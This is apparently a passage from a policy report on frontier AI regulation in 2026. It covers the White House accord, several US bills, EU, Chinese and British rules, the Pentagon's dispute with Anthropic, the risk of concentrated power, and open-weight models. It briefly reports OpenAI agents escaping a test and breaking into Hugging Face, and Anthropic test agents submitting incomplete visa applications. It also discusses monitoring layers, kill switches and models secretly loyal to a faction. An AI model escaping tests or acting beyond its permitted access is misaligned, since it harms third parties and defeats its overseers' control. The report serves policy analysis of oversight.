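The clearance of GPT-5.6 also shows how little a review before release can reveal. The administration approved the model three days before the attack on Hugging Face peaked, while GPT-5.6 Sol was taking part in the test that led to the attack. OpenAI's leaders did not know what the agents were doing, so they could not have told a government reviewer.

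### The White House accord

In September the administration turned to voluntary promises. On September 29 Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump has ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, lists its four layers of control:

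1. Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment, for instance for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor assesses whether the controls and monitoring work properly.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

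The first layer addresses what went wrong at OpenAI in July, since it covers models still in training and lists hacking as something to prevent. But the company sets up all four layers itself, and none of them places a government inspector on site. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. The accord says only that putting the commitments into law may make sense "over time". President Joe Biden obtained similar voluntary promises from AI companies in 2023.

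The accord had no timetable until December 3, when officials and the six companies agreed on the dates listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company must have minimum standards to audit against. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported the same commitments on December 6, before any of the deadlines had passed.

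The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this could create antitrust problems, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. If Congress wrote the standards, competitors would not have to agree on them among themselves.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported in mid-October that the task force had adopted its charter. It has 120 days to make recommendations, so its deadline is about February 1, 2027.

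MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that Clayton wants the government to police AI. One of his priorities is a process for reporting incidents, and the task force is considering whether to make reporting compulsory. He gave the example of Anthropic agents that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during tests between May and August. Officials told Anthropic to help those affected and to prevent it from happening again. Clayton also rejects the idea that a company can escape responsibility because its system acted on its own. However, the task force only coordinates and advises. If a company ignored it, any penalty would have to come from one of the agencies that the task force's leaders run, or from a new law.

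### Three bills in Congress

Three main proposals in Congress would replace these improvised powers with a statute. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by early December 2026. The table draws on Hashim and colleagues. Independent verification organisations are private bodies, licensed or approved by the government, that check a developer's safety practices.

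| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In the House since July; its Democratic sponsor is revising it | In the Senate since December 3 | Discussion draft |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| How the government can stop a model | Emergency order | Refusal of the approval that every release would need | Refusal of release, or emergency order |
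| Stronger state laws | Remain in force, in the revised version | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed published design, although some of it may change. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes the version that Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July. The bill covers any developer that has started training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and larger developers have more duties. A company with revenue above $50 million that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years must publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit and report the risks of models that it uses internally. A company with revenue above $5 billion that has spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the same period must also hire a verification organisation, which may see unredacted records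 at any time.

If that organisation concludes that a catastrophe is imminent, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on fresh findings. The secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one, and the developer could go to court. Anyone who disobeyed would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day. In the July version, this procedure would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That restriction would have made the June action against Anthropic harder to repeat, unless the administration claimed another reason.

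The conditions for an emergency order are strict. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The Hugging Face break-in did far less harm than that. OpenAI would probably have had to report it as a loss of control, but only once it noticed the break-in, which was days after the attack had peaked.

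Trahan changed the bill's treatment of state law on November 19. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, but the revision would override only weaker state laws. The full text was still unpublished on November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to help build new models. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes.

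Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It differs from the FRONTIER Act mainly in whether the government or the developer has to act first. An emergency power lets a model go on sale unless the government finds a reason to stop it, while a licence keeps the model off the market until the developer has satisfied the regulator. A licence therefore protects the public better against dangers that officials have not yet recognised, but it also delays harmless models. Neither power does much about a model that a company keeps for itself unless the law covers internal use.

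The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and a developer would be liable for harm to third parties from a model's unintended actions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow or the resources it devotes to developing them. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, and they consider the Act the strongest of the three bills.

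It is also the only one with formal support from both parties. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists two Democrats, Jacobs and Don Beyer, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy, as its sponsors. Maloy emphasises clear rules and an outside check on companies' work, and wants states such as her own, Utah, to stay free to set safeguards.

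The sponsors have little time, because bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats won both chambers in November, but in the next Congress they will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes normally needed to end debate, and Trump can veto whatever they pass. The SAFE AI Act would give the government emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after enactment. If the new Congress passed it on its first day, those measures would take effect in July 2028. The July version of the FRONTIER Act gave the regulator 180 days to write its main rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra both surpassed GPT-5.5 within 2026, so even a 180-day delay could span more than one generation of models.

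### The AI Kill Switch Act

A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, deals only with emergencies. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Developers would have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that developers would have 15 days to report an incident and could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill was still in committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends.

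The bill covers a system only if its training used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The computing threshold is close to those in other laws. The run of 10²⁶ FLOP described earlier would take 2.9 million chip-days on H100s, or about 70 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $140 million, so $100 million would buy roughly 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. As computing gets cheaper, developers will be able to do larger runs without reaching $100 million.

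The revenue condition is a bigger problem. A new model has no revenue from the previous year, so the bill might not cover it during its first months on sale, when people know least about it. Homeland Security could perhaps avoid this by treating successive versions as one system, but a developer would have good reason to contest that.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face attack and to the awkward use of export law against Anthropic. The bill would give the government a clearer way to shut down an established commercial model, but it probably would not have applied to the attack. Broadband Breakfast points out that a covered incident has to happen outside structured testing, and that the bill covers systems offered to third parties. The attack began inside a test and was led by an unreleased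 model. If the law had been in force in July, OpenAI could have argued that it did not need to report anything.

### Europe, China and Britain

Unlike the US administration, the European Union has a statute written for general-purpose models, the AI Act. It requires every company that offers such a model in the EU to document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carry systemic risk. Their developers must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

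These duties began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, with access to its source code if necessary. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as AI in recruitment, but not the enforcement date for general-purpose models.

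The Act also has one requirement that touches training: a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which it may know from its plans before the run is over. This can give a government early warning that it would otherwise have to look for in power readings and satellite images, but it depends on the developer's honesty. The Act mostly exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, so a European counterpart of OpenAI's unreleased research model would probably have been outside the law.

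*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports signs of a consensus on regulating frontier AI by having developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. The EU and several American states broadly follow this approach. Officials can then hold a company to its framework, although the company writes much of it.

China has had something closer to a licensing system since August 2023. Under its interim rules on generative AI, a company that offers a service capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. A national standard sets out how companies should test their models, including with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. Much of the testing concerns political content, discrimination and other unwanted answers, so a pass is weak evidence about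 whether an agent would break out of a test. The rules do not apply to models that a company develops without offering them to the Chinese public, and the regulator cannot use registration to control what people abroad do with downloaded Chinese models. China therefore has more formal control over release than the United States, but this law alone does not give it a better view of research inside companies.

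Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests the most capable models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, but it has no power to delay a release. In late 2024, it worked with its American counterpart, now called CAISI, to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Developers give the institute access by agreement, and they can decline to take part or ignore the results. It can warn a company or the public. Companies may share more with an institute that cannot punish them, and its tests can inform governments that do have legal powers.

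International bodies have so far produced declarations. On November 9, 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but The Next Web reported that the text contained no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera. CSIS says international meetings had by then shifted their focus from safety to sovereignty, investment and AI adoption. An agreement on frontier models without the United States or China would leave out the countries where most of the leading developers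 are based.

### Do these powers reach inside a data centre?

Few do. The table shows what officials can reach under the measures that were in use in December 2026.

| Measure | Legally binding? | What officials can reach |
|---|---|---|
| US chip export controls | Yes | Who may buy advanced chips and, in some cases, rent them |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | The hacking ability of a model shortly before release |
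| White House accord | No | Nothing directly; companies monitor their own training |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Notice of large training runs; documents and models on the market |
| Chinese rules on generative AI | Yes | Services offered to the Chinese public |
| British AI Security Institute | No | Models that developers agree to share |

Chip controls come closest to regulating data centres, but they restrict who can get the hardware, not how it is used. The government has also applied them inconsistently. The Commerce Department restricted the renting of chips to Chinese companies in November, but it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11. That is almost nine times the number Nvidia's chief executive cited for GPT-6 Astra, though many of the approved chips are older models. Lau and colleagues report that none had shipped by May and that Nvidia later halted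 its H200 shipments to China. They also describe a bipartisan attempt to add chip restrictions to the yearly defence bill. One candidate, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would ban Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. The ban would have no end date, so future administrations could not approve such deals at their own discretion.

A government could in principle stretch its other powers. Under the executive order, the NSA may assess models that are still in development, and the Commission may demand internal records from a company whose model is on sale in Europe. But neither power lets an official notice that a test has gone wrong, because that requires watching the work as it happens, which only the companies now do.

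The SAFE AI Act would change this most. Its evaluators could test a model before a company used it internally, the stage at which the July attack began. But evaluations can also be dangerous. The agents at OpenAI escaped during one, so the evaluators would also need authority over how companies isolate and monitor their tests.

The bill's possible limits on what goes into a model would be harder to enforce. To check a cap on compute, for example, CAISI would need the audited records and chip counts described earlier, and the US government has neither today.

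## Does central control put too much power in one place?

An agency with audited compute records and a count of every chip would know more about frontier AI than any official does today. With the authority to halt training runs, it could also delay a company it disliked or go easy on one it favoured. How serious this danger is depends on how centralised control becomes. Inspectors can oversee several companies and leave them to compete, while a licensing office decides which of their models reach the public. A government could also merge the companies into a single project, the most extreme form of central control.

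### One Western project or several?

Companies that compete to be first have a reason to cut safety testing short, and merging their work into a single project would remove that reason. A single project would have fewer systems to protect against theft of the model weights, and could draw on the government's own security experts. It would also be easier to stop, because officials who wanted a general halt today would have to order several companies to stop training and then check that each had done so.

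In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which it calls a rough note, the research organisation Forethought examines whether these advantages would hold for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Forethought expects a merger to reduce racing between Western developers, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside one project can still race each other and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition can also improve safety, because rivals look for faults in each other's systems and may build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

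The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Combining the West's compute could speed up American work, but bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could cancel the gain. A bigger lead would give the United States more time to pause when its models become dangerous, but a government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it politically hard to do so. China might also respond by merging its own projects or trying to slow the United States, for example by blockading Taiwan. *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), written for the research organisation RAND, describes a similar danger in a scenario where the US government takes over AI development and other governments start their own programmes for fear of being left behind.

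A single project might improve security less than it first appears. It would be a more valuable target, so attacks might be more serious and start sooner. If it grew very large, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies had. The government could instead provide or require strong security at each company. Forethought thinks a merger would probably protect model weights better against less capable thieves than against China, which has ample resources and would have a stronger motive to steal them.

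Forethought's main objection is that the project could concentrate too much power. Without Western competitors, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and the project would not need to sell its best models to keep up with anyone. It would also work more closely with the government. In the worst case, a small group could use the project to seize permanent control, perhaps by training its models to be secretly loyal to that group. Rules could reduce these risks, for instance by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models or by restricting its political lobbying. But the project, unlike competing companies, would not lose business by withholding its models. It would sell them only while its rules required it, and the people in charge might change or ignore those rules.

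Forethought concludes that nobody should be confident a merger would be good. Its best guess is that the harm from concentrated power would outweigh the benefits, because China would probably speed up and regulation could curb the worst racing among Western companies. It admits that this could be wrong if regulation fails, only a single project can be made secure, or China lacks the compute to respond. Forethought also puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who thought the risk was much higher might accept more concentration of power to reduce it.

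Forethought thinks good design matters more than the number of projects. A government could limit a single project to pre-training and safety testing, and require it to share its near-best models with private companies. Or it could leave several projects in place and require each to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

Events since then have weakened one of Forethought's premises. Congress has still not passed a law to restrain the race, and the September accord relies largely on voluntary measures, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) points out. But the fear of concentrated power looks more justified, because the US government has shown how it may treat a developer that refuses its terms.

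### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

From March 2025 the US military used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's models for national security work. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated the company as essential to it.

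On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws on March 3.

The Pentagon's case begins with who commands the armed forces. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations, control of which he said belonged to the president and the American people. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, feared the company could disable or alter a model during an operation. He also said Anthropic had wanted officials to call it in real time for any exception to its limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the military cannot plan with confidence if an essential supplier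 keeps control over lawful uses.

Anthropic answered that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing laws did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Its lawyer argued that the government could simply decline to buy a model that did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

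Anthropic won the first of its two cases on August 27, when Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and the wider bans. She found that the administration had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not see, change or shut down a model once the military had installed it. Michael had also emailed the company the day after the designation that the two sides were "very close" to agreement, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

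On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in Lin's case defines a supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after installation. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the judges thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

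The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, according to *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The different results under the two laws are compatible, but the courts disagreed about why the government acted. Lin found retaliation for speech, while the majority found a contract dispute because the Pentagon had kept working with Anthropic through years of public advocacy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that contractors must now agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

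Contractors still cannot use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), though the appeals court noted that the company's reported value had risen above $900 billion. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

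The Pentagon had good reason to want a supplier whose terms it could accept, but it could have ended the contract and hired another company. Hegseth's original ban went much further by covering contractors' business that had nothing to do with the military. Lin found no legal authority for the ban. If the same administration could also license models or halt training runs, it would have more ways to penalise developers for putting limits on their own products.

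Competition among developers gave Anthropic only partial protection. Hegseth told the company that he had other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. But *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, lists briefs supporting Anthropic from OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, and from several technology trade associations. By April the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model. A company with something the government wants can survive a dispute like this, but staff inside a single state project would be much less able to refuse.

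### Secrecy, favouritism and capture

Anthropic could at least challenge a published designation in court. The federal review of new models gives a developer less to challenge because the criteria are secret. The Center for American Progress warns that officials could give one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and leave out the other's. It also warns that they could hold back a company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. It does not allege that either has happened.

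But Trump has intervened in the affairs of a major supplier. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, 2026, during a scandal over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Lau and colleagues report that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied it directly. The directors had reason to listen, because Nvidia needs the administration's permission for many of its exports.

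In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) argues that such powers tend to grow. China's registration scheme began as a light requirement, but regulators started to withhold approval until a model's answers fitted official ideology. In May, Loesel therefore recommended that the United States keep its pre-release testing voluntary. The June export controls exposed a weakness in that advice, since the Commerce Department could have used them whether or not testing was voluntary.

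Companies can also gain so much influence over officials that an agency comes to serve the firms it is supposed to oversee, a problem known as regulatory capture. The risk is high in frontier AI because officials depend on the leading developers for technical knowledge, even when drafting the review framework.

Industry figures also advise the government in private. Hegseth named Elon Musk, who signed the September accord, co-leader of Project Meridian, a Pentagon panel on future military technology. Three watchdog groups sued over its lack of openness, and in November a federal judge called its activities "entirely opaque and closed to the public", according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). She ordered the Pentagon to preserve the panel's records but has not decided whether it broke the law.

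Regulatory capture can be hard to tell from good advice. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has given to members of Congress. The rules would cover only the largest developers, so they would not burden small competitors the way captured regulation often does. But the bill would override some state laws, and only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and only by asking a federal judge. Those terms would suit a large developer. They would also have protected Anthropic from the export controls in June, so the company has a legitimate reason to want them.

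### Would central control slow discovery?

Even an honest central authority might hinder useful research. The economist Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise*, draws this lesson from the Soviet Union, which put the first satellite and the first person into orbit but fell behind in computing. Its microelectronics centre at Zelenograd worked under central direction, while Silicon Valley's many firms experimented independently. Frey uses Friedrich Hayek's idea that planners can manage standardised operations but lack the local knowledge to choose well when nobody yet knows which technology will work.

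Frey also argues that making models larger is not enough for a breakthrough, but his evidence is out of date. He cites language models that scored about 5% on a reasoning test after growing 10,000-fold, whereas AP describes current models as expertly solving complex problems on their own. However, several competing companies produced that progress, so it does not contradict his main argument.

Soviet computing is an imperfect guide to an industry whose leading developers need tens of thousands of chips. Building and powering a large data centre is the kind of well-defined project that Soviet planners sometimes managed well. But finding better algorithms, which matters as much as adding chips, is much less predictable.

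Suppose that four equal companies merge into one project. The project would have four times the compute of each old company, which is worth about 15 months of algorithmic progress at the threefold yearly gain mentioned earlier. If central direction slowed that progress to a twofold yearly gain, the project would lose its advantage after about three and a half years. The twofold figure is invented, but the example shows that the advantage from even a large gain in compute could be temporary.

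The need for large sites therefore favours a few developers, but not necessarily one. Forethought adds that if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, a second project could also cover its costs. Frey's argument is strongest against a single project. It is weaker against licensing, which established firms can use to keep out newcomers, and much weaker against inspections, because inspectors who count chips do not decide what developers research. People who want AI to advance more slowly may welcome some delay, though they would lose useful discoveries as well as dangerous ones.

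### Limits on official power

The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model. It wants Congress to require clear rules and public disclosure, make restrictions temporary, and let developers challenge them in court. It also suggests that Congress might be able to overrule a restriction. The table shows how far each of three arrangements includes these safeguards.

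| | Published criteria | Judicial review | Time limit | Congressional override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current federal reviews | No | No set procedure | None on limited release | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Yes | Yes, after an order | 45 days, then 90; renewable | None known |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Yes | Yes, before an order | None known | None known |

Early summaries are less clear about how a developer could appeal under the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act. Under the MONITOR Act's licensing system, the useful time limit would be a deadline for officials to decide.

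Anthropic's two cases suggest that published criteria protect a company only if they are narrow. A law about adversaries did not cover Anthropic's conduct, but a law that applied to any person did. Procedural rules can also fail if judges defer to officials. Hegseth had to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The government's records in Lin's case did not show which alternatives he had considered, but the appeals court accepted his preference for a clean break. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says in its petition for a rehearing that the majority also excused missing steps because they would not have changed his decision.

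Lin's final ruling came 177 days after the designation. The two orders under the FRONTIER Act could last 135 days in total, so they might expire before a court reached a final decision. A developer would need a quick interim ruling, which it might not get. The appeals court took four weeks to refuse one to Anthropic in April, saying that it did not want to manage military procurement during an active conflict. Anthropic's draft would protect developers better by requiring a judge's approval first, but a dangerous model could keep running until the judge decided. A short emergency order followed by prompt judicial review would be a better compromise.

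A congressional override would be harder to design. Since the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha*, Congress has been able to cancel an executive action only by passing a measure that the president can veto. Congress could avoid the veto by making each restriction expire on a fixed date unless a new law extended it. The president would then need Congress's support to keep a restriction in place.

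## What changes when model weights are released openly?

When export controls took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026, its customers had to wait 19 days for it to return. If Anthropic had published the weights, anyone with a copy and enough hardware could have kept using it.

### From paid access to open data

Most leading American models are available only as a paid service. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights under a licence that may forbid some uses. A fully open release also includes the training data and code.

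| Can an outsider... | Paid access | Open weights | Open weights, data and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| run the model on their own hardware? | No | Yes | Yes |
| change the weights? | Only as far as the developer allows | Yes | Yes |
| check what the model learned from? | No | No | Yes |
| build the model again? | No | No | Yes, with enough compute |

People use the word "open" loosely. RedMonk (2026), an analyst firm, calls a model fully open if it has a recognised open-source licence. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, also requires detailed information about the training data. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases in a September 2026 report, and none met that requirement, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Developers have reason to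 withhold the data because publishing it would help their competitors and could invite copyright claims.

### What a downloader can do

A company that sells access to a model can log requests, suspend accounts or retire old versions, but it cannot do any of this to a downloaded copy running on somebody else's machine. A hospital could use a downloaded model without sending patient records to a supplier, and a laboratory could repeat an experiment years later on the same model. Users can also train the model further on private data, for example to make it better at a rare language.

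Anyone who downloads a model's weights could also run the model without safety filters like the classifiers on Claude Fable 5. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can weaken or remove those refusals.

Release is irreversible because weights are ordinary computer files, which people can copy and run without contacting the developer. Hugging Face could delete a model from its website, but copies already downloaded would still work. This also makes faults harder to correct. The developer of a closed model can replace it for every customer overnight, whereas a corrected open model reaches only the people who choose to install it, and anyone who prefers the faulty version can keep it and share it.

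### The hardware behind a free download

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, became the strongest open-weight model when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, 2026. It has 2.8 trillion weights, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Each weight normally takes up two bytes:

2.8 × 10¹² weights × 2 bytes = 5.6 terabytes

Storing the weights less precisely, at half a byte each, brings this down to 1.4 terabytes. That would still fill about 44 graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each, so almost nobody can run the model at home.

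Running the model takes far less hardware than a site like Abilene has, however. For Kimi K3, the previous version, the developers of a popular program for running models call for at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, while Mozilla's set-up lists 64 or more. At an assumed $5 an hour per chip, eight would cost about $350,000 a year and 64 about $2.8 million. A university or a medium-sized company could pay the lower figure. Most other users will rent the model from a cloud company. This brings back some of the dependence that open weights were supposed to remove, although users can switch hosts and keep the same model.

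Smaller open models are easier to run but less capable. In Mozilla's comparison, the best one that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top model on a general index, and the best one for a single chip scored 23 points below. However, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year or less.

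Training an open model from scratch costs more. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the same method as for the larger run earlier, that is about 168,000 chip-days on H100s, or 1,700 chips for 100 days. At $2 an hour per chip, the computing would cost around $8 million. This excludes failed experiments, salaries and data, and Kimi K3 is much larger. So the developers able to build a leading open model include more than the handful of American frontier companies, but they are still well-funded companies and states. Others can build on their work, as Moonshot did when it trained K3 further to make K3.1 Pro.

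### How well does the case for openness hold up?

Supporters of open release say it prevents any single company or government from owning the technology. This is true of models already released, because no one can take back all the copies, but less so of future ones, because the original developer usually decides what the next version will be and whether to publish it. Revenue is also more concentrated than use. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. Yet closed models earned 96% of model revenue there between May and September 2025. The two figures are a year apart, and large companies often buy directly from model developers, so they give only a rough idea of the whole market.

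Open weights help outside researchers, who can examine a network's internal calculations and alter them to see what changes. A customer with paid access sees only the model's output. But without the training data, researchers cannot easily tell whether a model solved a test problem or memorised the answer during training, or trace the source of an unwanted behaviour.

Prices fall because any company with suitable hardware can offer the same open model, so hosts have to compete. In one programming test, GLM-5.2 scored within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and about four points below Opus 4.8, at less than a fifth of the cost per test. Some open models are worse value. *On Kimi K3*, a review by the widely read AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, found that Kimi K3 was slow and tended to give long answers, which makes a low price per word misleading. The researcher Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects,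 his newsletter on open models, that open models make a task much cheaper once they can do it, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

Smaller countries could gain independence, because a foreign government cannot switch off a model that runs on their soil. news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists freedom from a supplier and control over data as the main advantages of downloading the model, but notes that one of this size needs very powerful hardware. Even with its own copy of Kimi, a ministry in Indonesia, Malaysia or Brazil might need an American export licence to expand the data centre that runs it, and it would depend on Moonshot for improvements. France has its own developer, Mistral, which published the weights of its Large 4 model in November, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*, but few other countries have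 one.

### How far behind are open models?

Researchers measure the gap between open and closed models by how long ago a closed model first matched today's best open one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. The lag grows daily until somebody publishes a better open model, and by December 3 it was 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind.

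Raschka's earlier figures do not show the gap narrowing steadily. On the day their weights were released, Meta's Llama 3.1 (2024) was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 (2025) was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 (2026) was 95 days behind.

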